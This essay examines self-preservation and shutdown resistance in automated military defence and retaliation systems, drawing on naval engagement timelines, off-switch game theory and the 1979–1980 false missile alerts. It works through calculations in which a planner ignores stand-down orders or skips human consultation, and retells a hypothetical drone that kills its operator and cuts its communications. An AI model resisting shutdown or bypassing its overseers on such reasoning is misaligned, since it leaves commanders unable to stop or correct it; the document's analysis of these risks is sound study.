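# Self-preservation in AI systems given authority to defend and retaliate

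## Defences that must act in seconds, and the worry about self-preservation

Automated defences detect an incoming attack and act against it without waiting for a person to approve each step. Navies have relied on them for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that can track a missile and fire on it by itself, became operational in 1982, according to the timeline of American ship defences in Whitely's *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (2001). Land forces use similar systems against aircraft and missiles, and a NATO research project has designed a software agent that would do comparable work inside military computers.

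AI safety researchers worry that an autonomous system pursuing a goal may come to protect its own operation, since it cannot reach the goal once somebody has switched it off. Defensive systems are an awkward case because adversaries do try to disable them, their designers often want them to survive, and some of them control weapons. If such a system also resisted a stand-down order, meaning an instruction from its own side to stop, hold fire or switch off, the people giving the order might have only seconds to notice and respond.

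### How much time an attack leaves

*Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) describes the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which links a ship's radars, decoys, missiles and guns into one network. The Earth's curvature helps to hide a missile that skims the waves until it is about ten nautical miles from the ship. At a supersonic half a nautical mile per second, the missile arrives 20 seconds later. A manual decision typically takes about 15 of those seconds, which leaves five. A missile flying at 600 knots would take a minute to cover the same distance, leaving about 45 seconds after the decision.

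Five seconds leaves little time for a reliable defence, because a ship usually needs more than one attempt at each missile. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of stopping a missile in M attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^M. At p = 0.8, one of the values that Prengaman and colleagues work through, three attempts raise the chance of stopping a missile from 80 per cent to 99.2 per cent. If four missiles arrive at once, the chance of stopping all of them is that probability raised to the fourth power, or about 41 per cent with one attempt per missile and 97 per cent with three. The engineers conclude that a realistic defence typically needs three attempts at each missile, counting decoys and guns as well as interceptors. A person who spends 15 of the 20 seconds deciding has lost the time for most of those attempts, even if the decision is right.

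Ballistic missiles come down from a great height, so radar can detect them sooner than low-flying missiles. *They both fly low and move fast*, a post on the blog Isegoria, quotes a Navy explanation that gives destroyers and cruisers "several minutes" to detect, track and fire at a warhead on a ballistic path, but as little as ten seconds for low-flying missiles. Crews in the Red Sea had less time against ballistic missiles. Early in 2024, while Houthi forces in Yemen were firing anti-ship ballistic missiles at merchant ships and warships, the captain of the destroyer USS Mason told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the ship could see one coming when it was one to two minutes away. That left the captain 9 to 15 seconds to decide, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*.

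A captain had only those 9 to 15 seconds to act, and by the engineers' figure a decision takes 15, which leaves almost no slack. Even so, CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* reports that four American warships in the area had shot down more than a dozen of these missiles.

It is harder to say how fast a defence against malware must act. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, the introduction to a book on the NATO design, asks for response times of "seconds or even less" where an intruder has taken control of a fast-moving car or a plane in the air. Speed is only part of the case for autonomous defence, because how fast a person can decide hardly matters if no competent person is watching. Sophisticated malware may begin by cutting or forging the link to the remote centre where the human experts sit, and a self-driving vehicle is unlikely to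 have an expert aboard.

### Permission to defend and permission to strike back

Any answer to this shortage of time involves giving a machine some permission in advance. *Defence authority* is permission for a system to use force against an incoming attack without a fresh human decision. *Retaliation authority* is permission to strike back at an attacker without one. Whitely describes a fictional battle that includes both defence and retaliation. A rogue aircraft and some coastal batteries launch missiles at a group of amphibious ships. The ships' defences start in semi-automatic mode and make the last kills in fully automatic mode. Meanwhile, the escorting destroyers fire five land-attack missiles at the batteries. Whitely describes automatic firing only for the defensive shots.

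That is a sensible place to stop, because retaliation requires much more knowledge. The radar track gives a system what it needs to intercept a missile, which is where the missile is and where it is going, but to retaliate the system also has to work out who launched it. In *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, Watson imagines a crisis in the western Pacific in which AI systems fuse satellite and radar data, raise an alert and generate options for a pre-emptive strike. Political leaders receive a brief with recommended responses within minutes, "while attribution remains probabilistic rather than certain". Faster machines shorten the time between detection and retaliation, but their speed does not in itself establish who attacked.

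Defence and retaliation also have different deadlines. An interception must happen before impact, so the attack sets the time limit. Retaliation can usually wait until the facts are known, unless the attack would destroy the weapons or kill the leaders needed to carry it out. That fear is the main argument for automating retaliation, and it motivated Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership is dead. Uncomfortably, it is also a reason to make a retaliating system very hard to switch off.

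The authority to defend carries its own dangers. It can lead to fratricide, the mistaken destruction of one's own or allied forces, as when Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. It can also start a war. Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, "war"* that automated self-defence could in effect delegate the opening of an armed conflict to a machine, for example through an unplanned clash between uncrewed vehicles at sea or an automated response to a cyber attack. In cyberspace, defence is hard to separate from retaliation, because disabling the server from which an attack comes both stops the attack and harms the server's owner.

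### One engagement, in the loop and on the loop

A system with a *human in the loop* cannot fire until a person approves, while one with a *human on the loop* fires unless a person stops it in time. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches these to the Pentagon's categories of "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons. The difference is easiest to see by considering how each arrangement would handle the same supersonic missile, ten nautical miles out and 20 seconds away.

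Suppose first that the ship has a human in the loop, so it does not fire until an officer approves. The software builds a track from the radar returns, estimates how likely the track is to be real, and shows the officer a recommendation to engage. Some of the 20 seconds have already gone, since a rotating radar takes several seconds to complete each sweep. The officer checks that the track is not a friendly aircraft and approves. Even if the 15 seconds for a manual decision began at detection, the missile would now be two and a half nautical miles away, and the ship might get one attempt to intercept it.

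With a human on the loop, the officers made their main decision before the missile appeared, when they chose an engagement rule for that sector of the sea. Prengaman and colleagues give a sample rule that covers airborne radar tracks faster than 500 knots, sets the identity threshold at "unknown", and authorises the automatic launch of two Rolling Airframe Missiles, which are short-range interceptors. Once the estimated quality of the track passes a preset threshold, the system orders the engagement unless an officer intervenes, and an officer who needs 15 seconds to reach a judgement will probably reach it after the launch.

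The engineers also specify how often each kind of mistake may happen. The system may give an officer a false recommendation once in x hours, where x is classified. When it launches missiles automatically, without human approval, a false launch may happen only once in 100x hours. But in the quick-reaction automatic mode, used when time is shortest, the limit is once in x hours again, even though nobody approves the shot.

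Orders and settings often determine whether a human must approve each attack or only supervises the system and can step in. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", which is the supervisory role. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, so the drone could do more on its own than its users allow.

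Some specialists would drop these terms altogether. An article in War on the Rocks argues that talk of a "loop" falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have, and that it is better to speak of human judgement. The ship example partly supports this, since officers exercised most of their judgement in advance, when they chose the rule. The terms are still worth keeping for one purpose, which is to specify what happens when the person does nothing.

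### Three things called self-preservation

*Shutdown resistance* is a neutral term for behaviour that prevents or delays an authorised shutdown, whatever its cause. A machine might keep running after an order to stop because its radio link is broken, or because of any of three things that people call self-preservation, each of which needs a different remedy.

A *self-protection rule* is a rule, written by designers or commanders, that lets a system act against threats to itself. For example, malware that expects a defensive agent on a computer will try to find and destroy it, so Kott makes "self-defense and self-preservation" a key responsibility of the agent and asks for stealth and camouflage. An investigator can look for such a rule in the design documents and the code. Deleting the rule should end the behaviour.

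A system can follow such a rule without having any goals. The Ship Self-Defense System compares a track's speed, identity and quality with values that people set beforehand. Its computers are inside the ship, so every successful interception protects them too, but nothing in the comparison represents their survival. Saying that the system "wants" to stay on would not help explain how it works.

*Instrumental self-preservation* means protecting one's own operation because being switched off would prevent one from achieving a goal. Suppose a planning agent must keep a network free of intruders until morning, and at two o'clock an administrator tries to shut it down for maintenance. If the agent's planner scores each plan only by the number of intrusions before dawn, plans that keep the agent running will tend to score better than plans that let it stop. The agent may then choose a plan that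 delays the administrator, even though nobody wrote a rule about shutdown. Investigators can test for this by changing how much a shutdown would affect the goal. If a second, equally good agent is ready to take over at once, the first gains nothing by staying on, and its resistance ought to disappear. Where the design exposes the planner's scores, investigators can also read the preference directly.

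*Trained self-preservation* is a tendency to avoid shutdown that a system acquired in training, whether or not it serves the present task. For example, if developers reward a language model for finishing tasks over many practice runs, and give it nothing when a run ends early, it might learn to work around interruptions in general and keep doing so after the task is complete. Strong evidence of this would be that the model resists shutdown even when staying on achieves nothing, and that copies from before and after the suspect training behave differently.

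These last two overlap more than the definitions suggest. A model can acquire a goal in training and then plan from it, and behaviour that looks pointless for the assigned task may serve a goal that the testers don't know about. If the behaviour continues after an experiment removes the obvious motive, that shows only that this motive wasn't needed. The distinction still matters to whoever has to fix the system. They can edit a written rule in an afternoon, but a planner needs a different objective or a reason to be indifferent to shutdown, and a trained habit may need more training, which might not remove it.

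### Two questions

Two questions apply to any system with authority to defend or retaliate. The first is whether that authority produces self-preservation, either by giving the system a reason to protect its own operation or by training it into the habit. The second is whether human checks still work in the time that an attack allows. Either problem can occur without the other. A gun that follows fixed rules can fire before its supervisor has time to intervene, even though it isn't resisting control. A planning system might resist a shutdown over hours, with people watching throughout.

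Some analysts think only the human checks deserve much attention. Watson sees the decisive danger in the speed of interacting systems, "not in autonomous rebellion". Erskine and Miller also dismiss the idea that AI systems will escape human control, and worry instead that leaders will hand decisions to machines that only imitate judgement. They expect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, to make this worse. If they are right, human review may provide no check even when the reviewer has plenty of time.

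This position is strong for systems like the one on the ship, which have no plans of their own to protect, but weaker for the agent Kott describes. Its designers would give it a goal and the ability to plan towards it, allow it to use deception against malware, and require it to keep itself alive.

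## Why a defending AI might resist being switched off

The theoretical argument about self-preservation concerns systems that can plan, which a warship's automatic defences cannot do. Its standard example is a chess robot. The roboticist Ronald Arkin ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might have preferred to hear about chess machines. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro picked up the remark in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), and argued that even a chess robot would try to stop people from turning it off.

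### From a goal to a reason to stay on

The argument has four steps.

1. The system has a goal. The chess robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players.
2. The system has a planner, which predicts where each available action would lead and picks the one with the best expected result for the goal.
3. Those predictions include the system's own future. An unplugged robot wins no games, so futures in which somebody unplugs it score badly.
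4. Actions that keep the robot running therefore score better, and the planner will pick them unless something else in the goal counts against them.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects such a system to harden its hardware, keep copies of its data in different places and guard against intrusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in general form in 2012 and called it *instrumental convergence*. Some means help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", in the wording quoted by Thorstad (2026) in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Staying in operation is the usual example.

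The "unless" in the fourth step matters because few real systems would be designed with a goal as narrow as the chess robot's. That goal covers only chess, so nothing in it weighs against harming the person at the plug. The third step is also weaker if another machine can take over the work. Omohundro accepts that losing one copy of a system matters less when many are running, but he expects each copy to protect itself anyway, because it can be surer of its own goals than of the others'.

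The strength of this tendency is still an open question. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would favour if its desires were picked at random. The agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. That gives Bostrom some support, but this leaning is much weaker than the chess robot's single-minded resistance.

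### Orders that the enemy may have forged

In the chess example, only the robot's owners try to switch it off. A defensive system also has an enemy, who would like to disable it before the main attack. If the system's goal is to keep missiles away from a harbour, staying on matters most when someone is trying hardest to shut it down.

An AI that deters attacks by threatening to retaliate has a further reason to survive, since the threat won't deter an attacker who can destroy the AI first. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the related idea that an agent might deter attackers by making retribution one of its goals, even when retaliating would leave it worse off, and letting them see that it has done so. An agent with that goal would have reason to keep itself running so that it could retaliate, even after there was nothing left to defend.

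The enemy can also lie. An attacker who cannot destroy a missile battery might send it a false stand-down order, so a good defender should not obey every message that tells it to stop. Suppose an order arrives, and let q be the chance that it is genuine. Obeying a forgery costs L, the damage done by an attack that nobody intercepts. Ignoring a genuine order costs C. The expected loss from obeying is (1 − q)L and the expected loss from ignoring is qC, so ignoring pays when

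(1 − q)L > qC, or equivalently when q < L / (L + C).

With L = 1,000 and C = 10, ignoring the order has the lower expected loss unless q is above about 99 per cent. Even if the order is 95 per cent likely to be a genuine one from its own commander, the planner would ignore it, because the expected loss is 50 from obeying and 9.5 from ignoring.

This sum doesn't include the system's survival, so a planner that put no value on its own existence would get the same answer. The commander would too, if 1,000 and 10 were the right numbers. But C depends on why somebody gave the order. A value of 10 might be reasonable if the battery keeps running through scheduled maintenance, but it is far too low if an officer has just realised that the battery is about to fire on an airliner.

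| Cost of ignoring a genuine order (C), with L = 1,000 | Ignoring pays unless q is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.1% |

A designer could set C high to reflect the value of keeping control, because a government that cannot stop its own weapons cannot keep a ceasefire. But at C = 10,000 the system would obey an order that was 90 per cent likely to be forged, and an enemy who discovered this would send many forged orders.

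Authentication raises q instead. Suppose that forged and genuine orders arrive in equal numbers and that every genuine order carries a valid code. If one forgery in 1,000 passes the check, an order that passes is 99.9 per cent likely to be genuine, and obeying is right even at C = 10. But this depends on the codes staying secret. If the planner assigns a 2 per cent chance to the enemy having stolen them, it should expect about 2 per cent of forgeries to pass. That lowers q to 98 per cent, and ignoring the order becomes the better choice again. Raising C to 100 as well would make obeying right, because the threshold would fall to 91 per cent. When C is low, even a system with good codes can be justified in disobeying if it slightly suspects that they have been stolen.

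### The drone that attacked its operator

The most famous example of a weapon turning on its operator is a story about events that never happened. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone trained in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missiles. In his account, reproduced in Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws*, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission, so it killed the operator. When it was told not to do so, it began destroying the communication tower that the operator used to call off the strikes.

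After the story spread, Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the drone was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Forever Wars replies that the denial does not address Hamilton's broader point, that nobody needs to run the simulation to see that the outcome is plausible. An experienced officer's judgement that the outcome is plausible carries some weight, but the story is not evidence of how any actual system behaves.

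The imaginary drone scenario is still useful for showing how scoring affects behavior. The drone earns points for destroying missile sites and none for obedience, so C is zero in the forged-order calculation and any gain justifies ignoring a veto. A penalty for killing the operator blocks only one way of getting around the veto.

The story also has a gap, because destroying the tower helps the drone only if it may fire without hearing from its operator. If it needs approval before firing, cutting the link would stop it from attacking any later targets, so it has a reason to protect the tower. It might also have a reason to make targets look more threatening than they are, to get more approvals. But an enemy could then disarm the drone by jamming the link. Designers who worry about jamming will want the drone to carry on when the link fails, which brings back its motive to cut the link.

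### When it pays to wait for a person

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *The Off-Switch Game* that human interruption can also help a machine achieve its goal. In their game, a robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing human oversight. It can announce the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

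The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure of the action's value to the human, U. Acting at once is worth the average of U. Waiting is worth the average of U with negative values replaced by zero, because a rational human stops the harmful actions and allows the rest. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting, and it is better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad. A robot that reasons this way has a motive to leave its off switch alone.

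A defensive battery in the robot's place might detect an incoming track that has a 90 per cent chance of being a real attack and a 10 per cent chance of being a friendly aircraft. Compared with holding fire, firing is worth +100 if the track is a real attack and −500 if it is a friendly aircraft. Firing at once is therefore worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. If the battery defers to a judge who always recognises a friendly aircraft, it fires only at real attacks, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. The difference of 50 is the expected harm that the judge prevents.

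In the original off-switch game, the AI loses nothing by waiting. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that Freedman and Gleave had already shown that the main results require this assumption. It is false in air defence. If the delay reduces the payoff by d, deferring is worth 90 − d, so the AI does better by deferring only if d is less than 50.

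The naval engineers' figures give a rough idea of how large d might be. Suppose a defence with time for three attempts at a missile, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, is worth +100, and consulting an officer leaves time for only one attempt. Against a single missile, the chance of success falls from 99.2 to 80 per cent. Deferring is then worth about 73, still far more than the 40 for firing without consulting. Against four missiles at once, the chance of stopping them all falls from 97 to 41 per cent, and deferring is worth about 38, slightly less than firing. In a heavy attack, the battery can therefore do better by not consulting the officer, even though the officer never makes a mistake.

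The off-switch game treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as the same move, but they are very different for a weapon, because a commander may have authorised it to fire without asking. A battery with that authority resists shutdown only when an order to hold fire arrives and it blocks the order or fires before the order can take effect. The same calculation can favour both behaviours. If an officer's interventions do more harm than good, a planner that scores only the outcome of the battle will do better by preventing them.

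### Judges who make mistakes

Officers make mistakes. Suppose the officer is wrong with probability e, whether the track is an enemy or a friend. Before any loss from delay, deferring is now worth 90 − 140e, because an officer who is wrong either lets an attack through or approves a shot at a friendly aircraft. If answers are instant, deferring beats firing as long as the officer is wrong less than about 36 per cent of the time. If the officer is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the value of deferring falls to 62, and deferring still beats firing only if delay reduces that value by less than 22.

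If a human judge approves every shot, deferring to the judge leads to the same shots as firing at once, so it is worth 40 minus whatever is lost through the delay. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations too readily, therefore weakens the human check and also removes the machine's reason to wait for it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the incentive to wait as

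Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess (this C is not the cost in the forged-order sum), and π′ measures how much more likely the human is to approve an action as its value rises. The robot has more reason to wait the more uncertain it is and the better the human's judgement is. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human intervened at random.

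Confidence therefore matters as much as speed. If the battery puts the probability that the track is hostile at 99.9 per cent, a perfect judge adds only 0.5 to the value of firing, and a judge who is wrong more than about once in 200 decisions makes things worse. That is fine if the battery's confidence is justified, but if a software fault makes it equally confident of something false, the same calculation leads it to disregard the person who could correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers about this overconfidence, and also about too much uncertainty, which makes a machine useless.

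Earlier work on the off-switch game assumed that the human errs mostly when little is at stake, which poorly describes an officer with seconds to identify an aircraft. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) drops this assumption. It solves the game for any pattern of belief and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A subtler difficulty is that the person and the machine may know different things. Garber and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that has been asked to delete some files. The user knows which of two operating systems is running, and the assistant knows which of the two its code suits. One kind of mismatch does little harm, while the other crashes the computer. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks first, but 1.75 if it runs the less dangerous code without asking and asks only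 about the other. So even when the user is perfectly rational and asking has no drawback, under the best joint policy the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

Something similar holds in air defence, where the machine has the radar returns and the officer may know that a friendly patrol is coming home early. Garber and colleagues prove that if the officer had all the machine's information, the machine could always defer and lose nothing. But they also find that giving the human somewhat more information sometimes makes the machine defer less. Better displays in the control room are worth having for other reasons, but they won't necessarily make the machine defer more.

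### Accidental wars and the selection of survivors

Machines could also cause a disaster without resisting anyone. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) argues that automatic retaliation can turn an accident into a war. As an example of existing interest in such systems, it cites MonsterMind, which the US National Security Agency was developing, according to a 2014 leak, to detect and block cyberattacks on American infrastructure automatically. It was suggested that the program might later launch counterattacks without human involvement.

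If several countries had such policies, a false alarm could set off one strike, which would trigger a real retaliation, and the exchange could be over before anyone had found the original fault. This has been called a *flash war*, after the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars of share value vanished within minutes. Every system in this scenario does what its owners authorised, and even if the systems obeyed stand-down orders, that would help only if someone sent one in time.

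The comparison with markets is limited because trading algorithms react to one another all day, whereas retaliating weapons would seldom have anything to react to. Share prices also recovered quickly after the crash. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the analogy but presents the military version only as something "we can imagine". The mechanism is credible, but the crash does not show how likely it is to occur between armed states.

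Hendrycks and colleagues make a separate argument about self-preservation that does not assume the AI plans ahead. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires only variation, inheritance and different rates of spread. AI systems vary, developers build new ones from the most successful old ones, and some spread more than others. A lower chance of deactivation might help a system spread. A system could gain this advantage without any cunning, for example if people become unwilling to switch it off because a power grid depends on it.

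For weapons, this selection would happen through procurement. Armed forces keep the defences that survive exercises and battles, and a design that keeps operating despite interruptions may do well in both. But armed forces also give the stand-down orders, and they can reject a system that disobeys them. Selection would favour resistance mainly if they tested systems for survival against the enemy but seldom for obedience. That is a plausible mistake, but *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* supports it with analogies from biology and social media and gives no military example.

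The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio expects self-preservation to arise in several ways. His blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise* describes military organisations that build agents for cyberwar and find that more autonomy makes the agents stronger. An agent ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks might then adopt subgoals that nobody intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), adds the case of a system that seizes control of its own reward signal and must keep running to go on collecting the reward. The paper also says that some operators may deploy self-preserving AI on purpose.

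Defence is an obvious place for that to happen. Bengio's blog post advises developers to "definitely avoid designing survival instincts into AI systems", yet the NATO cyber-defence design explicitly requires self-preservation. A rule that lets an agent hide from malware is much more limited than an instinct, and the 2025 paper is about far more capable machines. It describes the likelihood of catastrophe as unknown and bases its argument on precaution. It proposes a separate AI with no goals of its own, which would estimate the harm an agent's next action might do and block the action if the risk were too high. One clear advantage for air defence is that this check might be much faster than an officer's.

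### Why a machine might not resist

Arkin thinks armed robots have an advantage over soldiers because, as he writes in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, they "do not need to have self-preservation as a foremost drive, if at all". A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot first. A commander can sacrifice a robot, so it can hold fire until it has confirmed its target.

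This is a good argument about machines that guard only themselves. If a robot holds fire and the person in the doorway turns out to be an enemy, the army loses a robot. But a ship's defences protect several hundred people, so holding fire puts them at risk whether or not the system cares about its own survival. Leaving out a survival drive also doesn't answer Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot never had one. Arkin's robot would also need a goal that ranks restraint above completing the mission. Arkin's earlier work was less settled. *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, by Arkin and Moshkina, describes an autonomous robot that might use lethal force "for the robot's own self-preservation", and lists the ethics of this as unclear.

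Thorstad objects to the general argument because staying on could serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together. The agent may also value human welfare or respect for human wishes, and either could outweigh the benefit of staying on. Predicting resistance therefore requires specifying which goals the agent has and how it weighs them. Thorstad is right, and the forged-order calculation depends on those weights, since a designer can reverse its result by giving enough weight to obedience.

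Formal proofs also need extra assumptions. The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what happens if it stays on will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing its off button. Thorstad objects that this describes an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. A dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street, but may prefer to drop it once its owner says so. If people urgently ask a machine to shut down, they have also probably seen a danger, so the machine should raise its estimate of the harm it would do by continuing.

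For a defensive system, this reply is only as strong as the authentication of orders. A stand-down order is evidence of danger if it comes from the commander, but evidence of a coming attack if the enemy forged it. The more often enemies forge orders, the less a rational machine should infer from receiving one. Thorstad's reply also wasn't meant for this setting. It concerns agents whose actions would lead to existential catastrophe, but a defensive system can do serious harm on a far smaller scale. For example, a missile battery that ignores its commander for ten seconds can kill everyone aboard a full airliner.

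Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar give another proof. Training doesn't cover every situation, and they assume that all sets of rewards that fit the training equally well are equally likely. Many of those sets favour staying on in a new situation, so they conclude that an agent will probably avoid shutdown there. Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible, because a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes has learned something about theft and is unlikely to steal an albino one.

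Modern AI systems generalise from their training, so its content matters a great deal. A cyber-defence agent might meet thousands of hostile attempts to disable it during training and hardly any genuine stand-down orders. It could reasonably learn from this to treat interruptions as attacks. Thorstad accepts that training should include plenty of shutdown requests. Researchers have since measured shutdown resistance in language models, so there is now empirical evidence as well as proofs.

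### Making a system indifferent to shutdown

One approach is to build an agent that gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a 2015 attempt by Nate Soares and colleagues, who adjusted an agent's goal so that it would accept being turned off but otherwise behave as before. If the agent expects 40 points from staying on, the adjusted goal also gives it 40 points for being shut down, so it has no reason to resist. At best, this made the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, which removed its motive to sabotage the switch but gave it no motive to keep the switch working.

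A more recent approach removes the preference for a longer run before shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button postpones shutdown. The reward encouraged the agents to choose at random between short and long runs, and to collect as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad, who describes the work, objects that indifference makes agents perform worse. In one example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and only the longer run leaves time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but the indifferent agent chooses at random whether to press it, however many coins the longer run offers. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a "safety tax" and argues that developers should establish how serious shutdown resistance is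 before accepting it.

Making a defensive system indifferent to how long it operates could greatly reduce its usefulness, because an enemy attack can also end its operation. A battery that is truly indifferent will not resist a shutdown by its commander, but it will also not try to evade a missile aimed at its radar. The designers would have to restore that behaviour with a rule for self-protection against hostile action. To follow the rule, the system would have to distinguish a hostile shutdown from an authorised one, so it would again need to judge whether a stand-down order was genuine.

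## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Commanders can be under great pressure to save a weapon from destruction even when no machine involved has a goal of its own. A land-based nuclear missile sits in a silo at a location the enemy knows, so a surprise attack could destroy it before anyone used it. *Launch on warning* means firing such missiles when sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads land. The pressure to launch comes from where the missiles are based and from a policy of not losing them. The American warning computers of 1979 and 1980 only processed sensor data and displayed the results, and did no planning that could take their own survival into account.

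Bombers on the ground are vulnerable too. Brown (1980), the US defense secretary, explained in *False Missile Alerts*, a memo to President Jimmy Carter, that Strategic Air Command (SAC) had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s. It now kept them on the ground, so it had to ready them on any missile warning, however unlikely. Commanders wrote this self-protection rule, and people carried it out. The precaution is reversible, because crews can shut down their engines and a bomber in flight can turn back. Launching missiles to protect them from the same threat is irreversible, because nobody can recall them.

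### How many minutes a warning leaves

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarms, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's introduction to a set of declassified records, says that infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's motor, gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and early-warning radars gave about 15. It says the warning might be only three to seven minutes for a missile fired from a submarine near the coast. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, estimated that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

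If officers wait for radar to confirm an intercontinental attack, half of the 30 minutes has gone. If the president then takes three to seven minutes to decide, 8 to 12 remain for everything else, including the officers' own discussion, sending the order and firing. In a submarine attack there may not be time for both a second check and a decision. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, faced this problem at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. Radar had picked up a spent rocket falling out of orbit, and the Pentagon telephoned him to report a submarine missile launched off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom wondered how to use the remaining "four or five minutes".

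The main American safeguard was to look for an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. Satellites detect heat, and radars detect solid objects in flight. Suppose each falsely reports a mass attack on one day in 1,000. If the faults are unrelated, both would do so on the same day only once in a million days. A computer that handles data from both sensors can link the faults.

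Officers at four command posts assessed the alarms by conference call. The posts were at SAC headquarters, the Pentagon, a reserve site in Maryland and NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. The calls had three levels. The first was a *missile display conference* among duty officers. A *threat assessment conference* brought in senior commanders and began steps to protect the forces, and a *missile attack conference* would have brought in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, by the senators' figures, the duty officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats, or about two a week. Four alarms reached the second level, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

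### Exercise data on live screens, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack from a software test entered NORAD's live warning system. The system automatically passed the warning to the other command posts, as designed. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way.

According to Brown's account of the timing to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds because they also received data directly from some of the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally, and the satellites showed no launches while the radars had detected no submarine missiles. NORAD's staff began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. The Pentagon had called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. Wright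 (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that the warning centre contacted radar sites, which confirmed that they saw no attack.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that eight minutes passed between the first appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. Some of the submarine missiles on the display could have landed in that time if they had been real, so the officers' doubts in the first minute mattered more than the formal assessment.

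By then NORAD had launched ten fighters. The president's airborne command post had also taken off, without the president. Sources disagree about whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown wrote that none did and that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated, but Wright says bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* also reports that the missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. Brown had the best access to the facts, though his memo also supplied reassuring points to use with Congress and the press.

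The archive's records suggest that test software somehow passed into the regular warning display, although early press reports blamed somebody for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, puts the cost of the separate test site built afterwards at $16 million.

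### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early summer of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the device that assembled the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's screens received their data by another route, and its staff had no display of the messages they were sending. SAC's screens could therefore show an attack that did not appear on NORAD's.

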